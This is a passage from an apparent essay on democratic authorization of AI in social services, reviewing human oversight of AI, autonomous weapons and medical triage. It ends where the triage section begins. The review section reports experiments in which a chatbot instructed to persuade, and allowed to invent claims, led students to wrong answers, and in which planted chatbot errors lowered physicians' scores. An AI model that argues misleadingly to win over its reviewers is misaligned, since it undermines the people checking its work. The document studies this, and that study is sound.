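Individual choice satisfied all 1,000 counselling clients because each could have either an AI or a person. Suppose the human service needs $200,000 a year to stay open, or $200 from each client. The first client to leave for the AI raises the cost for each of the others by about 20 cents. Once 700 have left, the remaining 300 must each pay about $667. Some of them will leave too, and the service may close. Nobody chose that outcome, and even some of the 700 may have wanted a human counsellor available if they ever needed one. The town could subsidise the service, but the clients could not arrange that through their individual choices.

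It is also hard to say who counts as directly concerned, which political theorists call the boundary problem. If everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part, decisions about a widely used AI system could require a vote of much of the world. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues for a right of individuals and communities to influence AI systems, partly because companies train them on data produced by the public, a group that could include almost anyone. A narrower principle includes only people who can be forced to obey the decision. It would give benefit claimants a say over a benefits agency's AI, but would give a shop's customers no say over its chatbot.

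Actual negotiations follow neither principle. A works council does not represent the job applicants whom a hiring system rejects. The WGA can do little for someone who never gets a first writing job because studios need fewer writers. At the benefits agency, managers and staff could agree on a system that ends overtime and does not monitor caseworkers, but refuses twice as many eligible families.

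In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Before a public agency or school board signs an AI contract, it would publish a plain account of what data the system needs and who can suspend it. The people affected would have time to raise concerns, and the agency would explain which concerns had changed the agreement. This would give the eligible families a hearing, but the agency would still decide.

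Firms are directly concerned too, since they pay for the system and lose money if it fails. But employers rarely choose what their workers would choose. If a firm wants to replace its translators with AI, a translator who objects can resign, but that helps the firm, which no longer has to dismiss her. To have more say, she needs a right that the firm cannot ignore, and somebody has to grant it. German works councils have such rights because parliament passed a law, and it would take another law to give job applicants a place in the negotiations.

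## Whether checking each result is enough

If human reviewers reliably corrected an AI system's mistakes, it would matter less who had decided to use it. A claimant could expect the right payment whether a parliament, a works council or a vendor had chosen the system. People who want AI to do whatever it does better could add a reviewer as a precaution, and some people who want certain decisions left to humans could accept a machine's draft. So it matters how many mistakes reviewers catch.

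Imagine a reviewer at the benefits agency who has to approve or change 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 144 seconds for each. If 5% are wrong, she sees ten wrong ones a day. If she catches 40% of those, she corrects four and approves the other six.

She will also change some recommendations that were right. There are 190 of these, so if she wrongly changes more than four, or about 2%, she causes more errors than she corrects. This gets harder to avoid as the system improves. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong and she still caught 40% of the errors, she would cause more errors than she corrected if she wrongly changed more than about one correct recommendation in 250.

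The 40% is an assumption. In experiments, the share of errors people catch varies widely with the kind of error and with what they know.

### What reviewers miss

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A benefits reviewer with the same habits would spot a mistyped income but often miss a misapplied rule about who counts as a dependant.

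A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about the effect of proper pay. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer rejections. They made fewer needless changes as well as fewer good ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

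These were crowdworkers with no training in emissions accounting. Experts can also show automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

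Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice, and those physicians scored significantly lower than the ones who got sound advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

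Reviewers might learn from experience which systems to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered a set of reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbot argued either for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

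| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the correct answer each time | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students told nothing | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

The 10-point gap in the bottom row could easily be chance, so without feedback, seeing four wrong answers in a row did not clearly protect students from accepting a fifth. Other students saw only a one-line answer with no argument. Across all conditions, 17% of them were swayed, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An AI's arguments can make its mistakes harder to reject, even though they may make the AI look easier to check.

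The researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, which a benefits agency presumably would not do. But the agency's reviewer resembles the students who got no feedback. When she approves a wrongful refusal, she may find out months later if the claimant appeals, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to complain.

### When people check, and when it pays them to

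The easiest remedy is to warn people that the system can be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources works better, apparently because it makes answers easier to check. But an explanation alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising.

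Reviewers need some sign of which answers to check. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no measure of the AI's uncertainty did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. People who saw its uncertainty about the answer as a whole reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. This was an improvement, but about half of the wrong answers still went unsearched.

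An observer also can't easily tell whether someone has really checked a result. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some of those who trusted chatbots most checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again.

Weak checking, which psychologists tend to explain as a bias or a mental shortcut, can also be a rational choice, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, or give it to AI and either check the result or not. Checking takes effort, and each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. The worker weighs success against effort, but the institution usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

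In the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She values a success at 8 and a failure at −6, while the institution values them at 14 and −12. Suppose that doing the task herself takes effort she counts as a loss of 2, that the institution counts only 30% of that loss, and that she is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is pointless.

| | Worker does the task | AI does it, unchecked |
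|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% |
| Value to the worker | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Value to the institution | 6.9 | 4.9 |

She delegates, and the institution is worse off, even though nobody has misjudged how good the AI is. Improving the AI can also lower the success rate on her tasks. If a task takes her only 1 unit of effort, doing it herself is worth 3.5 to her, so she does it. But if the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating becomes worth 3.8, so she switches, and the success rate on her tasks falls from 75% to 70%. This problem disappears once the AI outperforms her, but by then much of the reason for having her check its work is gone too.

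Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how real data could fit the model. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case and matched the experts in 39.5%. These figures come from one clinician and 38 cases, so they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it. In the model, paying workers to check leads more of them to do so, but the employer has to be able to observe the checking, and a log of who opened a fact-checking tool would not be enough.

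### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments continue to rely on human review. Keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

The best-known criticism of this approach is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The most demanding require meaningful involvement, for instance that the official understand the system and be able to overrule it.

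He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. An agency can satisfy a ban on full automation by employing someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, but people often follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, sometimes adding their own biases. Policies that require meaningful involvement tend to rely on explanations and training, which have not reliably solved the problem. Green concluded that people cannot do what these policies require. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial systems seem safe to adopt and helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

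Green proposes scrutinising the system before an agency adopts it. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The research on reviewers is a good reason to demand the agency's evidence, but an expert regulator could assess that evidence instead of the public. To show that the public should give the approval, Green also needs an argument about who may hold power over other people, like the one Stone and Mittelstadt make.

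Someone who thinks AI should do whatever it does better could accept all of Green's evidence and conclude that agencies should dismiss the reviewers. Some medical research supports this. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that where AI alone outperformed humans, having a person double-check its work made the results significantly worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which about half of 50 physicians could consult a language model. Their median score on diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the rest. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those who could consult it had good advice available and made little use of it.

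So Green and his opponents can agree that having a reviewer does not make a system safe to adopt, but they disagree about what should follow if the system performs well without one.

An agency could not meet Green's standard just by citing published experiments, because most of the controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). But it could slip recommendations it knows are wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. If it then told the reviewers which ones they had missed, they would also get some of the feedback that made such a difference to the students.

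### Three hundred thousand refusals

Reviewers also need time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme example at the American health insurer Cigna. Its software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. If they did not match, a company doctor could sign the refusal, often in a batch with many others and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

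Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the process was a way to pay routine claims faster, that it applied only after patients had received care, and that the software was a simple matching tool, not AI. The last point is fair, but the doctors had the same role as someone who reviews an AI system's recommendations.

Patients filed a class action in California that July. In 2024 the state passed a law that allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law took effect in January 2025 and also requires AI tools used for these decisions to take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances. But doctors were already signing Cigna's refusals, so the law will change little unless regulators look at how doctors reach their decisions.

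Blaming only the doctors would be unfair. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who relies on software to rate job applicants because her managers encourage it, her training was poor and she has no time to do otherwise. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the officer's department, but not from the managers who set those conditions. The officer can honestly give her own reasons and still be unable to explain the applicant's ranking.

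### Where review works

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found it and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing familiar tasks therefore seem less prone to the bias, though the radiologists in Dratsch's study showed it on familiar tasks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

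*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, also provides some reassuring evidence from ordinary practice. Researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests the physicians kept thinking for themselves, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught, because the researchers had not planted any.

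In experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to engage with the task before seeing them. The agency could have its reviewer form her own view of each claim first, but then she would be doing much of the work the AI was supposed to save. It would make more sense to do this for a small share of claims, such as the types the system is known to get wrong.

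Review is most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks, and the claimant is the person who most often has it. She may know that the income on file belongs to her brother, or that she left the job in March. She can use this information if somebody has the authority to change the result.

Suppose all 200 of the day's recommendations are refusals, and the agency issues them unchecked and has the reviewer hear appeals instead. Ten people are wrongly refused, and five of them appeal, as do ten of the 190 who were rightly refused. The reviewer now has 32 minutes for each case. If she corrects four of the five wrongful refusals that reach her, she corrects as many errors as she did by checking every recommendation, and 15 people get a proper hearing.

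This depends on people appealing. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a refusal of this kind, and at that rate the reviewer would see one wrongly refused claimant every two days. People who are ill or frightened, or who don't read the language well, may be the least likely to appeal. Appeals also come too late for someone who could not pay the rent in the meantime, and they are useless once a weapon has been fired.

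Even if AI alone makes fewer mistakes on average than AI with human reviewers, a reviewer's power to overrule it still matters to a claimant who can prove that it made a mistake about her. The better average does not justify leaving that mistake uncorrected. An agency could let the system decide most claims and still give staff the power to correct proven errors, as long as they keep the skill to recognise them.

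### What a perfect reviewer would miss

Even a reviewer who caught every error in an individual file would miss some of the most serious problems. If the system wrongly flags 4% of men and 6% of women, and she sees 100 of each in a day, she will find four wrongly flagged men and six wrongly flagged women, a difference too small to raise suspicion. Over a million claims, split evenly, the system would wrongly flag 10,000 more women than men. To find such a pattern, someone has to compare whole groups, as Amsterdam did in its pilot of Smart Check.

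A reviewer also has to judge each result against a standard, which she normally takes from the agency. If a vendor has set *w* too low, so that the system refuses many families to avoid a few overpayments, a refusal can be correct by the agency's rules even though most voters would reject it. Likewise, an official who checked Robodebt notices against the scheme's own unlawful method would have approved them.

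She could object to the method, and a good agency would listen, but she has no authority to change it. At 144 seconds a claim, she also has hardly any time to think about the method. The people who delegated the work set that pace when they decided how many reviewers to employ. If they introduced the system to save on salaries, they have a reason to keep that number low.

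## Lethal force

Nobody can appeal against being killed, so the decision to delegate to AI matters more when an army uses it to help kill people than when a benefits office uses it. Arguments about "killer robots" often treat three separate decisions as one. An army can let a weapon select and fire at its own targets. It can have software recommend targets for people to approve. A government can also let AI help decide, or decide alone, whether to start or escalate a war, possibly with nuclear weapons. A country could sensibly permit one of these and forbid another.

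The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator (DefenseScoop, 2023). By that definition, autonomous weapons are decades old. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor would be too slow, and hardly anyone objects to them. The dispute is mainly about weapons that select people as targets. Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already been used in war, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

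China defines autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as only those that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off, as Breaking Defense explains. A drone that hunted people by itself for a week would not count if it had an off switch. China can therefore support a ban that would cover almost none of the weapons an army might want.

When software only recommends targets, the weapon is not autonomous even under the American definition, but the software may still largely determine who dies. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 report for +972 Magazine, described such a system. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held across the list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds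 on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The decision to start or escalate a war differs from both, because nobody can measure how well a machine would make it. An army can test how well a drone recognizes targets thousands of times, but there is no record of thousands of nuclear crises from which to work out an error rate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right, but one case does not prove that people are better at this than machines, and an AI might reason as Petrov did.

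Governments could also delegate escalation without meaning to, even if they only let their weapons return fire. Suppose two rival navies each let their drones answer an attack with twice as many missiles as the attacker fired, and one drone fires a missile by mistake. If each reply took 30 seconds, the tenth would come within five minutes and contain 1,024 missiles.

### Responsibility, dignity and the laws of war

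The philosopher Robert Sparrow made one of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thinks a war can be just only if somebody bears responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines an AI aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not foresee what it would do. The officer who launched it did not order the attack and could not control the aircraft. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

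One reply is that the officer can take responsibility in advance. If she releases a weapon knowing that 1% of its targets will be the wrong people, she has chosen to run that risk, much as she does when she orders artillery fire near a village. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame her for behaviour she can neither predict nor control. But a reliable error rate is a kind of prediction, and she could refuse to use a weapon that lacks one. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose mistakes nobody can anticipate.

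Other opponents are more concerned with the person killed. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that a human has to judge whether each killing is legitimate. He compares this to a trial, where an automatic verdict might be correct but would deny the defendant due process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not hold power over life and death. He asked states to suspend work on such weapons while they agreed on rules.

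Victims of war rarely receive this kind of consideration even now. A family hit by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away received none, and it might care more about its chance of surviving than about who or what chose the target. Asaro's defenders can answer that a person at least decided to fire at that place at that moment. This clearly distinguishes a shell from a drone that searches a city for hours, but only slightly from a drone released over a single trench for a minute. So the dignity argument is stronger the more of the decision is left to the weapon. It also counts against some recommendation systems, since 20 seconds is hardly enough for a person to judge whether a killing is legitimate.

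The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. He designed an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block unlawful ones. He compared robots with how soldiers actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

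Arkin's argument has become more plausible as AI has improved, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why a civilian should accept a higher risk of death. But it applies better to the rule of distinction than to the rule of proportionality. Distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and an army can test how often a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter, although the enemy will try to fool the machine. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No test can show how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, because that is a value judgment, like the benefits agency's *w*. Software could apply one such judgment to every attack in a war.

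Fewer mistakes per attack also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and machines would kill 6. If the machines are so cheap and so safe for the army using them that it attacks 2,000 times instead of 1,000, they kill 12 civilians where soldiers would have killed 10.

### Wars that need few soldiers

Whether armies would attack more often depends partly on what stops them now. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who have to fight a war and pay for it will hesitate to agree to one. A government that fights with machines still needs money, but it needs far fewer people willing to risk their lives. Heyns warned that the public might lose interest in wars that kill so few of its own people, and come to see such wars as normal.

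Some evidence supports Kant. *Drafting Support for War* (Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, 2011) reports survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve conscription, largely out of self-interest. The wars were hypothetical and the study was not about robots, but it suggests that people judge a war differently when they might have to fight in it.

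The law can have the same weakness. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days, or 90 with an extension, unless Congress authorizes them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit without this authorization. It argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. By that reasoning, a war fought entirely by machines might not need authorization from Congress, however many people it killed.

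Soldiers can also refuse orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army went ahead without him, and he went to prison. But a ruler usually needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and has to worry that they won't. Engineers could build AI weapons that refuse unlawful orders, but then somebody has to decide which orders they refuse, and a ruler who controls the software could change that decision.

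This argument seems to value soldiers' deaths as a way of restraining politicians. It would be wrong to keep soldiers in danger for that purpose, and the restraint often fails, as it did in 1914. But a country can protect its soldiers and still keep a public check on war. If fewer people have to agree to fight, the legislature should have to approve more of the decisions about war. It could vote on whether the army may come to depend on autonomous weapons, and could require its own consent to each war even if no soldier is at risk. Lethal force also meets the conditions that make a vote necessary for other delegations, since its targets cannot opt out and people disagree about its aims.

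### Meaningful human control

Many opponents of autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. It attracted wide support partly because it was vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise by setting two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

One condition, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If soldiers surrender, the reason for attacking them is gone, so a weapon that meets this condition stops attacking. The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

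Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and the account is useful because it distinguishes human approval from control. A naval commander might release a drone over an empty stretch of sea to attack one type of warship for an hour. If she understands the drone well, and it can recognise a ship that is surrendering or rescuing survivors, she arguably has meaningful control. An officer who gives final approval to a target every 20 seconds without knowing how the software chose it probably does not.

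But a dictator's weapons could meet both conditions. They might follow his reasons perfectly, and he might understand exactly what they do and accept the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object if his reasons were immoral, but they set out to explain what control is. A general with admirable reasons might have it without anyone's authorization, so an army can have meaningful human control over weapons that the public never agreed to.

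### Who decides in the United States

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each attack. Horowitz, who by then directed the Pentagon office that worked on the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons, but DefenseScoop reported in October 2023 that the department was staying quiet about those reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a sign that the Pentagon took the subject seriously, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

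The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a major command for autonomous warfare is a decision to rely on it, and the executive branch has been making that decision on its own timetable.

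Congress has mostly asked to be informed. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, which puts members in much the same position as Amsterdam's council with Smart Check. The act for 2025 is firmer about nuclear weapons, stating as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

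In 2026 a Senate committee approved a defense bill that would go further by putting some of the directive's testing rules into law and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also refers to human judgment but doesn't specify what that would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". If that is the aim, the definition of human judgment matters more than anything else in the bill, and it would be left to the Pentagon.

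On January 9, Hegseth told his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Anthropic's chief executive accepts, however, that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons.

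The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" has a good democratic argument behind it. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a supplier should not decide how a country defends itself. Lazar made the same complaint about Google and Apple when they chose the design of contact-tracing apps. But the demand is only as democratic as the law, and Congress has said very little about when a machine may choose whom to kill, so in practice the Pentagon, which wants the weapons, would decide when to allow it.

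Anthropic also only declined to take part, as a doctor may decline to assist at an execution. It did not set national policy, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. This defence would be weaker if only one or two companies could build the systems an army needs, because their contract terms would then have the effect of law.

### What governments have agreed

A statute would still leave out the people whom the army might attack, and only a treaty gives their own governments a say.

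Most governments want one, or at least want talks. In 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained, Breaking Defense reported. In December 2024 the full Assembly passed another by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and each country has one vote whatever the size of its population or army.

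The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus. In August the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules and warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In early September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's review conference in November had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

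Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2:00 on the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. ABC News confirms that the outcome was two more years of talks with no commitment to binding rules, and reports that activists blamed both the United States and Russia.

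Requiring consensus makes this kind of result likely. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is about 28% (0.99 to the power of 128). Real governments influence one another, but one determined opponent can still block a text. The rule has a reasonable aim, which is to protect states from obligations they never accepted. But it also makes the absence of a ban very weak evidence of what most governments want, and even weaker evidence of what their citizens want.

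The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also discussed the subject directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Early in 2026 both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). That September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

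After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" is the administration's term for super intelligence. The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing whom to shoot, while the second would allow that as long as a person had launched the operation. Both require only that a human be involved, so the officer with 20 seconds per target would satisfy either one.

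Both versions come from Bessent's CNBC interview after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement may still be useful, since rivals sometimes start with a shared phrase and fill in the details later. But a legislature cannot ratify remarks in an interview, and as long as the two versions differ, it would be hard to tell whether either country had broken the agreement.

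### Which of these counts as authorization?

| Instrument | Who decides | Who can change it | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A company and a ministry | Both together, or either by ending the contract | Voters, soldiers and the people targeted |
| Ministry directive | Officials under an elected government | The same officials or their successors | The legislature, unless it steps in, and the people targeted |
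| Statute | The legislature | A later legislature | People in other countries |
| Treaty | Governments, often with their parliaments' approval | The parties together, though one can usually withdraw | People whose governments do not represent them |

A contract is not collective authorization, even when its limits are wise. A directive comes closer, because the officials who write it answer to an elected president. On Erman and Furendal's account, that could be enough if the legislature had set the aim and left the officials to carry it out. Congress funds the weapons, but that doesn't necessarily amount to approval, because legislators vote on thousands of defense budget items at once and may never have considered whether machines should choose human targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive that binds it.

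A statute that addressed the question openly would give collective authorization within the country that passed it. It would not justify the weapons to the people they might kill, and a treaty would do that only in part. A country could use a statute to decide what its own forces may do and a treaty to bind its rivals to the same limits.

### If an adversary does it first

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons think their country will have to build them anyway, because an enemy will. The reasoning is easiest to see with made-up scores for how well one country does, where higher is better.

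| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country adopts | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the country does better by adopting. The rival faces the same numbers, so both adopt and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. If the numbers are roughly right, the argument justifies adoption by a country acting alone, but both countries also have a reason to want a treaty.

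Countries would have to be able to verify compliance with the treaty, which is much harder for autonomy than for missiles or warships. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. Inspectors might more easily check rules about where armies use autonomous weapons, or whether those weapons attack people, because violations would leave evidence on the battlefield. Even so, a country that doubts its rival's honesty has a serious reason to prepare in case its rival cheats.

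The strength of that reason depends on what the AI would do. Against a swarm of drones, a defender who waits for human approval may be killed before it comes. When software recommends targets, a commander can often take more than 20 seconds to decide, and striking the wrong people rarely helps win a war. A nuclear power can deter an attack without a machine that launches in seconds, as long as some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. Bessent himself said that competition with China would not affect the agreement to keep humans involved in major operations.

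An adversary's progress also does not justify letting a ministry decide alone, because armies take years to develop weapons and train people to use them, which gives a legislature time to debate. The legislature could authorize autonomous defences against missiles and drones now, and allow weapons that choose human targets only if a rival deploys them first and a committee with access to the intelligence confirms it. The law could expire after a few years, so legislators would have to vote again. They would need to pass it before a crisis, while the army still had people who could fight without the machines.

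## Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by priority when there is not enough care for all of them at once. Nurses do it in crowded emergency departments, and doctors do it when more people need intensive care than there are beds. Whoever sets the order may determine who dies, even though the hospital is trying to save everyone it can.

Every triage decision combines a prediction with a rule. The prediction is how likely a patient is to survive with and without the treatment. The rule sets the order of treatment based on these predictions, for instance by putting the sickest first. Hospitals can find out whether AI or doctors predict better by checking predictions against what happens to patients. But they can't use records of past patients to show that the sickest ought to come first, because that depends on what people think they owe one another.

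### Two beds, four patients

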